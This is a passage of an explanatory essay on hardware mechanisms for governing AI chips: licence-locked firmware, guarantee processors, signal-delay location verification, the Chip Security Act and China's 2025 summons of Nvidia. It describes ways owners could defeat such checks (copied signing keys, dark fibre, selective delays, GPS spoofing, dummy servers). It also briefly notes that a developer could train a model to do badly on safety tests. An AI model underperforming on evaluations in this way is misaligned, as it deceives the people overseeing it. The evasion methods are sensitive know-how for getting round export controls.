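Rohlf also wrote that the scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since a buyer will choose a chip without it. This goes too far, because if unlocked chips are scarce, a buyer has to pay more for them and may not find enough. But he was right that the lock gives China another reason to make its own chips, and he noted that China had signalled at least 18 semiconductor projects for 2024.

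*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) builds on an earlier firmware design. It proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a new chip, each of which would check the authorisation independently. An attacker could then no longer unlock the chip by disabling one circuit.

This does not protect the signing keys. Anyone who steals the regulator's key can issue licences for any chip, and anyone who steals the manufacturer's key can sign firmware that ignores licences. For the regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. A thief would then need two keys, but two regulators would also have to stay open and agree before an honest customer could run a chip.

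Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made more modest claims for similar firmware in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their chips would disable themselves if they were moved without authorisation, detected signs of tampering or reached the end of their licence. They expected this to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to provide perfect security, and they wanted to keep ordinary export controls as well. This is the most defensible case for licensing. Firmware that half of all smugglers could defeat would still help an agency with one officer in Southeast Asia, but it could not justify selling the same chips freely to China.

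That limits the appeal for manufacturers, who expect access to more customers in return. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to promise chip firms easier access to some export markets if they built the security features. O'Gara and colleagues thought regulators might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls. They thought such features were more likely to keep the controls from spreading to more countries.

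### A processor that checks the work

A licence turns a chip on or off but cannot distinguish one kind of work from another. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a chip apply more detailed rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that nobody should be able to bypass the chip's check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024) and expanded it in a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research-funding agency, in April 2025.

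The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes placing a second chip, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read all data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it can encrypt and sign what comes out. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the private key and can blow fuses to ruin the AI chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can set it off remotely.

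The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for the work it monitors. If three groups of chips contributed 4, 5 and 3 times 10^24 operations to a model, their processors could add up the receipts and report only that the total is below the limit of 10^26. The verifier would not learn the exact total or the design of the model.

Receipts could also help show that a company has not trained something in secret, if they account for all the computing its chips could have done. A thousand H100s at full speed can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a month. If the owner has receipts for 2.0 × 10^24, the remaining 0.6 × 10^24 would be enough to train GPT-3 almost twice, so the owner would also have to prove that the chips were otherwise idle. This check covers only chips with guarantee processors, so, like Shavit's scheme, it depends on a complete list of chips.

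The same hardware could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It might stop a training run at a certain size, or require a safety test before training continues. It could encrypt a finished model so that only approved devices could run it, which would address the copying that Shavit left aside. If a licence expired, the chip could, instead of shutting down, apply a simple rule such as a limit on how many chips may work together. The processor might also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

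There are some rules that no processor can enforce. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a search for security holes in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Safety tests are also unreliable if a developer can train its model to do badly on them.

The study describes a design and a research programme, and estimates that a secure version would take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers hardware built into new chips, retrofits, and changes to firmware or software alone. The cheapest option uses a server's network card as the guarantee processor and replaces the enclosure with locks, seals and cameras. By 2026, for other reasons, Nvidia was selling some of the parts, including support for confidential computing across several GPUs, and network cards that can sign reports on their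 own firmware. None of these products counts training operations across a data centre, enforces a treaty limit or comes in a tamper-proof enclosure.

The authors hoped export policy would create demand for the rest, and cited the Diffusion rule's security conditions for data centres abroad as an example. BIS abandoned the rule a month later.

Trust in the factory is a further obstacle. FlexHEG is meant to be open source so that rival governments can examine the design, but they also need to know that the finished chip matches it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available methods for checking this and concluded that none is sufficient alone. Weis had the same worry about the TPM more than twenty years earlier.

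### Who could turn the chips off

A government that can withhold licences from smugglers can also withhold them to put pressure on a foreign company. In 2003 Anderson joked about a button that would turn off China's PCs, and a licensing office for AI chips would have a slower version of that power. Officials could not stop a chip at once, but they could refuse to issue the next licence, and the owner could no longer use the chip once the current allowance ran out. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, would have a week or a month to object. That delay offers some protection against a hacker or a hasty official, but little against a settled policy.

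CNAS replied that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because users would know about the licences and could prove facts about their work without revealing the details. This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of coercion. The purposes of a licence could also expand. Fist told Wired that developers might be allowed to deploy a model only after it had passed a particular evaluation (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). The same licence would enforce this rule, which might be a good one but goes well beyond catching smugglers.

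Manufacturers could also use this control. O'Gara and colleagues count it as an advantage that a company such as Nvidia could stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips, a use its terms forbid. Anderson had objected to the same kind of control over PCs.

Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware among the ways governments might use compute, alongside physical limits on connections between chips and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They do not go as far as recommending it, and they warn that compute governance can concentrate power and expose commercial or strategic secrets, and that badly designed versions could do more harm than good. They propose exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, reserving such controls for risks that justify acting before harm occurs, regularly reviewing which technologies to control, and placing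 legal safeguards on how officials use their powers. An export licence for a shipment to a known smuggling hub could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a licence for every AI chip in the world would need much stronger evidence of danger.

FlexHEG's designers propose two possible safeguards against abuse. One is to require several major states to approve each rule, so that no single state could use the chips for its own ends. The other is to have the hardware verify claims without enforcing anything. They argue that this second option would give governments no coercive power they lack today, since a determined state can already monitor its data centres. But such monitoring is very expensive now, and a state may do it far more often once the equipment is in every chip.

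David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally had a stronger safeguard in mind, in which the rules would limit future rules so that no later update could make chips report on their owners. This was supposed to make the idea safe for users, but he and his co-authors concluded that early versions probably could not do it. Engineers would have to define a back door precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and write permanent firmware without mistakes. Early devices would probably also need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owned them and where they were.

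### Old chips and cheaper training

New hardware is useful only once enough chips have it. CNAS estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years. Counting from January 2024 and allowing another four years for adoption, the new chips would make up most of the world's stock between mid-2029 and early 2032. Petrie proposed starting with firmware, since the same licences would work on later hardware. But a firmware update works only if owners install it. He suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases, which might persuade a cloud company but not someone whose chips are already in China. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster, which is true of the largest training runs but less so of the many models that need only a few hundred chips.

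Better algorithms cause a similar problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens as a capability becomes steadily cheaper to reproduce. The number of people who find it worth acquiring grows faster than the number whom governments are prepared to trust with it. A verifier can respond by lowering its limit, but it would then have to inspect more chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halves every year, it falls to an eighth after three years. By Shavit's arithmetic, inspectors would then have to open about 6,200 chips a year in the fleet of 100,000 H100s, instead of 771.

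Shavit replied that the most worrying abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, so monitoring those runs gives society time to prepare. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect FlexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive work, though they hope that models trained on such chips could be restricted to running on them. Neither reply helps once someone else can train an equivalent model on ordinary hardware. The time gained from the controls depends on how soon that happens, and a licensing scheme that takes until 2030 to cover most chips may come too late for the models it was meant to control.

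## 2024 to 2025: finding a chip's location from signal delay

Checking a chip's location requires less new hardware than counting its operations. In April 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed doing this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, a method most later proposals also use. Their paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald also works. It argued that manufacturers could probably add the check through a firmware update, because AI chips already had secret keys and could sign messages. Brass and Aarne estimated the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

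### Timing a signed reply

The message comes from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The exchange has three steps:

1. The landmark notes the time and sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key, much as an H100 signs an attestation report, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.

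The nonce stops the owner from preparing the reply in advance. Changing the chip's clock doesn't help either, because only the landmark's clock counts.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and the chip uses some of the time to sign. Therefore

**distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2**

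Each millisecond of round-trip travel corresponds to at most 100 kilometres. If a reply arrives after 8 milliseconds and the chip spent 2 of them signing, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away.

The signal may have spent part of those 6 milliseconds waiting in a queue or following an indirect cable, so the measurement shows only that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark. If the owner delays the reply, the round trip takes longer and the circle of possible locations grows. To make the chip look nearer, the owner would need a signal that travels faster than light in fibre.

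Radio waves and the laser beams between satellites travel faster than signals in fibre. They move at almost the full speed of light, which corresponds to 150 kilometres of distance per millisecond of round-trip delay. If a verifier used that figure in the formula, no owner could beat the limit with a faster signal. But IAPS experimented with real delays and concluded that honest chips would often fail such a test, perhaps more than half the time. It used the fibre speed instead, because a satellite link would take a smuggler a lot of effort and might lose its speed advantage when the signal switched between cable and laser.

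### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China, including the island of Hainan, is about 1,970 kilometres from the landmark. A signal takes at least 19.7 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre, so any reply that arrives sooner did not come from China.

The table assumes that the landmark makes no allowance for signing time.

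| Where the chip is, and how the reply travels | Round trip | Chip is within | China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, straight cable, instant signing | 3 ms | 300 km | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur, cable twice as long, 5 ms to sign | 11 ms | 1,100 km | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur, traffic routed through Hong Kong, 5 ms to sign | 56 ms | 5,600 km | No |
| Shenzhen, straight private cable, instant signing | 26 ms | 2,600 km | No |
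| Shenzhen, same cable, owner holds the reply for 10 ms | 36 ms | 3,600 km | No |

The legitimate chip whose traffic goes through Hong Kong fails the check, and its delay alone does not distinguish it from a smuggled chip. Raising the limit to 60 milliseconds would let it pass, but would also let the chips in Shenzhen pass. The verifier would do better to ask the data centre for a more direct connection or to rent a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur.

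Signing time can also make the test give the wrong result. If a chip took 20 milliseconds to sign, it could not pass this landmark's test even if the two were in the same building. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the owner could possibly produce the signature. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and the owner manages to sign in 2, the owner gains 3 milliseconds, or 300 kilometres, and a chip in Hainan can pass. IAPS's own formula does not subtract signing time, which makes the circle larger than necessary but never too small.

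Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor must do it. An unsigned memo that builds on IAPS's work, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that the chip first identify itself and that the landmarks then time a series of pings, short messages that a computer returns. If the main processor could answer the pings alone, the timing would locate only the processor, and the GPU might be in another country. The memo therefore says that the processor should only relay messages that the GPU has signed. The danger of the GPU being elsewhere is real, since the TEE.fail researchers passed Nvidia's check in 2025 with a report from a GPU in a different computer. Timing the GPU's signature would at least have limited how far away that computer could be.

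### Delays on the real internet

IAPS illustrated the method with measured delays between data centres. In its example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit becomes 4,848 kilometres. The area within that distance includes much of China, so officials would have reason to investigate.

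Tokyo is only about 400 kilometres from Osaka and Shanghai about 1,360, so both circles are more than twice as wide as they need to be. The assumed signal speed also matters. At the full speed of light, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 kilometres, which reaches Shanghai, so the honest owner would fail.

Internet traffic often takes long detours because its route depends on agreements between network companies. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might go through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. A delay of 356 milliseconds shows only that two machines are within 35,600 kilometres of each other, which rules out no location because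 no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

Some of this delay comes from temporary congestion, which can only slow a message down, so the unsigned memo recommends that each landmark take about 20 measurements and use the fastest. For persistent detours, it recommends choosing landmarks with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use.

### How many landmarks, and at what price

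Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The 1,100-kilometre circle around Singapore contains both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. If a second landmark, in Penang, gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 1,000 kilometres of Penang, which excludes Jakarta.

A verifier can narrow the region further by measuring how fast messages normally travel. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours a method in which landmarks ping one another to estimate the greatest distance that a given delay is likely to represent. The estimate holds for about 95 per cent of the measured pairs. The memo cites studies that located computers to within about 100 kilometres in this way, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

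This extra precision makes the estimate less certain, because no physical limit stops an owner from sending messages faster than normal internet traffic. One way is to rent dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries only the renter's messages and avoids the usual congestion and detours. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Owners can also distort the estimate by adding more delay for some landmarks than for others. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres and had a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

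GeoComply, which sells location checks, argues in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) that the laws of physics prevent an owner from making a chip look nearer than it is. This is true if the verifier uses the speed-of-light limit, except for a small error because some signals travel faster than those in fibre. If the verifier instead estimates distance from normal traffic, an owner can use dark fibre to make the chip look nearer.

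Export officials can mostly use the stricter limit, because they need to know whether a chip is outside China, not its exact location. IAPS thought several dozen landmarks would probably be enough. Western Europe or Australia would need only a few, because they are far from any restricted country, while each major city in East Asia might need its own. Chips near a border are harder to verify. A landmark in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, would have to receive a reply within 1 millisecond to show that a chip was not in Kaliningrad.

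IAPS tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. In 2025, Transformer reported a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The top of that range is under 7 per cent of BIS's 2024 budget. Staff to follow up failed checks would probably cost more than the servers.

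The landmarks need protection, since an attacker who controls them can report false times. IAPS cites an experiment in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. GeoComply suggests that landmarks regularly time one another, so that false delays reported by one server would conflict with its neighbours' measurements. IAPS is wary of placing landmarks in China, where they would give more precise results but state agents could access them.

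### Tests with real chips

Supporters of location checks often cite demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported that one had succeeded with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs in Google's data centres. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also mentions working prototypes. Neither account identifies who ran the tests or gives the distances and errors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 version "rudimentary". The demonstrations are reasonable evidence that an H100 can respond to a landmark, but they don't show how often a chip legitimately located in Malaysia would pass the check. Nvidia later built optional software that also uses communication delays (The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip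 smuggling*).

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed published measurements. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer with no special access could check the advertised location. In one test, they timed messages between a server in Sofia and 30 landmarks. Each delay limited the server's possible location to a circle around a landmark, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The result ruled out New York and Sydney, among other places, but could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

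They did much better when they sent messages to the rented server from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 devices returned a round-trip time. One time was impossibly short for the device's registered location, probably because the operator had registered the wrong place, so the researchers discarded it. The other measurements placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device's time of 0.79 milliseconds was enough by itself to put the server within 79 kilometres of that device.

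For a V100, an older Nvidia chip, measurements from 167 devices gave a result within 270 kilometres and again ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest usable device was farther away, and its circle had a radius of 298 kilometres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible but of "relatively low precision". The B200 result suggests that precision depends largely on whether a landmark is nearby.

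However, these tests measured the distance to the server's network connection, and no GPU signed the timed replies. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU by a pattern of tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, and argue that this pattern would expose an owner who answered the landmarks from a different machine. But they measure the pattern in a separate step, so a server in the right city could answer the pings while a distant GPU supplied the pattern. The providers had no reason to cheat, and nobody in these tests tried to distort the location estimates with a relay or added delay.

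The B200 result also matters for privacy. Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about a customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". The check wouldn't reveal the work, because the chip only signs a random number, but a dense network of landmarks could reveal the chip's city, which some owners would rather keep secret.

### Satellites, network addresses and inspectors

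Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning built into the chip alongside ping-based checks. The other methods in the table are older than the signal-delay method, except the return request, a recent proposal.

| Method | What it can establish | How an owner could deceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Position to within about 3 to 100 metres | Broadcast a false signal with equipment costing about $200 |
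| Network address | The network through which the machine connects | Send the traffic through a computer elsewhere |
| Signal delay | That the chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Copy the chip's key to a computer near the landmark |
| On-site inspection | Which machines were in the building that day | Put out dummy servers |
| Return request | That the owner can deliver a particular chip within a day or two | Put its serial number on another chip |

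Satellite positioning is by far the most precise of the remote methods, but civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. University of Texas researchers once used fake GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. Data-centre walls also tend to block the signal. The unsigned memo suggests using the authenticated signals of Galileo, the European satellite system, as an additional check near borders, but the owner would have to install an antenna. IAPS also warns that someone might be able to record even protected signals and replay them elsewhere.

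IAPS thinks satellite positioning and network addresses are good enough for checking companies that have little to gain from cheating and are very afraid of being caught. It recommends signal delay for firms that would spend money on deception but want to keep it secret. A government that doesn't mind being caught could probably defeat signal delay too, although it would have to build and maintain the deception for every chip it wanted to hide.

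Unlike a landmark, an inspector can examine a chip that is switched off or still in its box. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the staff who receive them and test whether the machines work, since the Super Micro indictment describes dummy servers and an impostor. Video inspections would be cheaper but easier to fake, so the auditor would ask staff to do unexpected things, such as holding up a code. Chips can also be moved after an inspection. GeoComply cites a December 2025 press report that DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad and were then dismantled and shipped to China.

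Avellar and Grunewald also describe random return requests, in which BIS would pick a chip from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose a Malaysian company has secretly sent 80 of its 1,000 chips to China. By the formula Shavit used for inspections, 28 requests would have a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to be a small burden, since data centres already replace faulty GPUs. But at the rate they cite, 0.45 per cent a year, a company with 1,000 GPUs replaces only four or five annually, so 28 requests would add noticeably to its work.

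One proposal is to use signal delay for routine monitoring and send inspectors when something looks wrong. This seems sensible, because a landmark server can check thousands of chips a day at almost no extra cost, while an inspector can find out why a chip failed the check.

### Copied keys, silent chips and moves between checks

A landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the signing key. If an owner extracts a chip's key and copies it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer will pass every check while the chip runs in Shenzhen. There is no published case of anyone stealing an Nvidia GPU's key, but in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point to laboratory tools that might make this possible, such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes.

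They propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. The landmark also sends a random number that changes how the race is run, so the owner can't reuse an old result. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many such numbers before selling the chip.

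Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, with 10 runs for each of two random numbers. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. They have not yet shown that the pattern survives years of use, temperature changes or transport by lorry, or that it can distinguish between thousands of chips. They also have not ruled out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to produce its results.

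The more immediate problem is that the program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, far longer than the signal takes to travel. If an owner could make the program 1 per cent faster, for example by overclocking the chip, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. For now, the fingerprint is more useful for checking which chip is present than for measuring how far away it is.

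A chip that is offline cannot respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that this leaves officials with little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. The unsigned memo proposes requiring owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. For data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits.

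Chips could also be designed to slow down or stop working if they went too long without passing a check, which would give owners a strong reason to keep them connected. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where the manufacturer sells them. Such a lock would need a trustworthy clock, as an expiring licence would. False failures would also do much more harm, since a change in an internet provider's routing could shut down a compliant data centre. The memo recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious results over several hours or days, and not adding automatic shutdown until tests show that the system is accurate and secure.

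A passed check shows only where the chip was when it replied. If the checks are monthly, an owner can pass one in Kuala Lumpur, fly the chip to Shenzhen and use it for several weeks before missing the next. Daily checks would reduce that time to about a day. They could help officials identify the supplier before it sent another shipment, though they would not bring the chip back.

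## 2025: location checks reach Congress, and China questions Nvidia

On 5 May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House of Representatives, would soon introduce a bill to stop smuggled chips from working. Foster was a former particle physicist who had designed several chips. Under his bill, export-controlled chips would have to provide proof that they were where their licences allowed, and chips without a valid licence would not start. The Commerce Department would have six months to write the rules.

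Foster said that the technology for the location check was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts told Reuters the same, and two people with knowledge of Google's operations said that the company already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. Tracking is much easier there, because Google owns the chips and has no reason to falsify their location. Tim Fist, by then at the Institute for Progress, argued that even a rough, country-level location would help BIS, which did not know which exported chips to investigate first. Preventing a chip from starting was technically harder, and Foster still wanted to ask the chip makers how they would do it.

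### A phone in the data centre

Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published at the end of May, explained how both parts might work. He would put a small trusted device inside the data centre, close enough to the chips to time their replies in microseconds. A cheap version could be an unmodified iPhone plugged into the building's network, with satellites confirming its position. The device would send each GPU a nonce in turn. Light travels almost two miles in 10 microseconds, so a signed reply within that time puts the GPU less than a mile away. At 10 microseconds each, checking 100,000 GPUs would take one second.

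The one-mile figure is optimistic because the 10 microseconds have to include the time the chip needs to sign. If signing takes a millisecond, the same test can only place the chip within about 150 kilometres. The phone would also struggle to receive satellite signals indoors.

For the second part, the owner would renew each chip's licence perhaps every six months. When the chip started, it would check the licence against a trusted timer, which Foster believed Nvidia's modules already contained. The scheme fails if the owner can start the chip with unapproved firmware. Foster could not tell from Nvidia's public manuals whether a debugging mode allowed this.

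Foster said openly that his aims went beyond stopping smuggling. He expected governments to require companies to report what they did with large numbers of chips, and a company that stopped reporting would have to explain itself at the next licence renewal. He did not want President Trump to decide alone who could run a GPU. Six countries could instead each hold part of the licensing key, with any four able to issue a licence. No single government could then cut off a data centre, although any three could do so together by refusing to sign. He hoped that international conferences on AI safety would eventually negotiate the conditions for a licence. Foreign buyers who feared that a tool against smuggling might later serve other purposes could cite these statements from the congressman who proposed it.

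### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May, according to his press release, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later, with Foster as one of its leaders. Foster said that he and Cotton agreed on "approximately nothing" else, and that his partners on the House China committee had mostly been trying to make careers out of being tough on China.

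The U.S. House bill, the *Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. It did not prescribe a method. Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. None of these provisions would stop a chip from working if it failed the check.

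The reporting duty had a gap because it relied on comparing a chip's location with the one given in the application for a licence or other authorisation. Sales to Malaysian-owned buyers, for example, needed no licence, so there was no licence application to compare the location with.

The bill included Foster's idea of chips that refuse to start only as a subject for study. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would examine ways to resist tampering, ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It would estimate what each method would cost, whether it might introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. If Commerce judged any method appropriate, it would have to require it on exports within two more years. Officials could therefore have imposed an off-switch within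 three years of enactment without another vote in Congress, although the bill itself did not mandate one.

A draft dated 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' revised *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed much of this.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days | One year |
| Ways to comply | Any feasible way of verifying location | Site audits, certification by a US company that controls the chips, timed replies to a landmark server, or another method Commerce accepts |
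| Subjects of the study | Tampering, verifying a chip's work, altering smuggled chips | Tampering and other ways to prevent misuse |
| Off-switch or new hardware | No limit on what Commerce may require | The Act does not oblige Commerce to require either |
| Competition from foreign chips | No provision | Yearly assessment, and a power to waive the Act's requirements in some cases |

The longer deadline was sensible because IAPS thought the firmware might take as little as six months, which under the May bill would have left Commerce no time to write the rules first. The wider choice of methods helped data centres that are cut off from outside networks, but it also meant that an exporter could comply through audits alone, without any chip signing a nonce. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment were allegedly set out to deceive that kind of audit.

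The Act states that nothing in it should be read as requiring Commerce to demand a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause removes a possible duty but does not take away any power Commerce has under other export law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, overstates the clause when it claims that the text explicitly forbids kill switches.

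Huizenga's version of 29 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept these changes but was still unfinished. Commerce would have two years to complete the study but only one to report the results to Congress. The clause on records still contained the drafters' question about which record exporters were supposed to maintain.

### The summons over the H20

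The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, as Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended that Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips to ensure that the chips were not in countries of concern. It set no deadline and required nothing of manufacturers. The administration had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China.

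On 31 July, about two weeks after that decision, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives a fuller version of the regulator's statement, which cited serious security problems in Nvidia's chips and US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The statement also said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. The regulator acted under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

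The regulator did not describe any flaw in the H20 or name the experts. Its claim about tracking resembled what Foster had told Reuters. Its claim about remote shutdown went further than the published evidence, since Foster was still asking how to build a licence check and Petrie had only estimated how long a prototype might take. The H20 was also an odd chip to single out, because its performance was just below the thresholds of 3A090, the main entry covered by the Chip Security Act, and the Act might not have applied to it. A check meant to show that a chip is outside China would also be of little use on a chip that Nvidia had legally sold there.

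But Foster's plan had connected tracking with shutdown before the regulator did, and the bill before Congress still included the study of altering smuggled chips, even though the July draft had removed it. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) also placed the summons in the context of Foster's proposal and the AI Action Plan.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal security review would be more serious. In 2023 the US memory maker Micron failed a review that took less than two months, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its chips. Nvidia had a strong reason to reassure the regulator, because China had brought in $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in its latest financial year.

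China wanted to build up its own chip industry, so it could benefit from suspicion of Nvidia whether or not the suspicion was justified. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested using Chinese-made chips and operating systems for sensitive tasks. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

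### Nvidia's denial

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson said that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia published a longer reply within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. The reply appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, so Nvidia was addressing Beijing as well as Washington.

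In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as tools for performance monitoring and bug reports.

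The post is a good argument against secretly disabling customers' chips. It barely addresses location checks, which would not disable anything and could be done openly. Nvidia has separately called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia's denial was false, but a Chinese customer could not fully check it, because Nvidia keeps some of its security code closed. The GPU also accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so if the US government ordered a licence check, Nvidia could write one and refuse to sign firmware without it. An owner could keep running the old firmware, so this is not a hidden kill switch. But because Nvidia could add a check later, a promise about current chips might not reassure someone who worries about future laws.

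### What a location check would add

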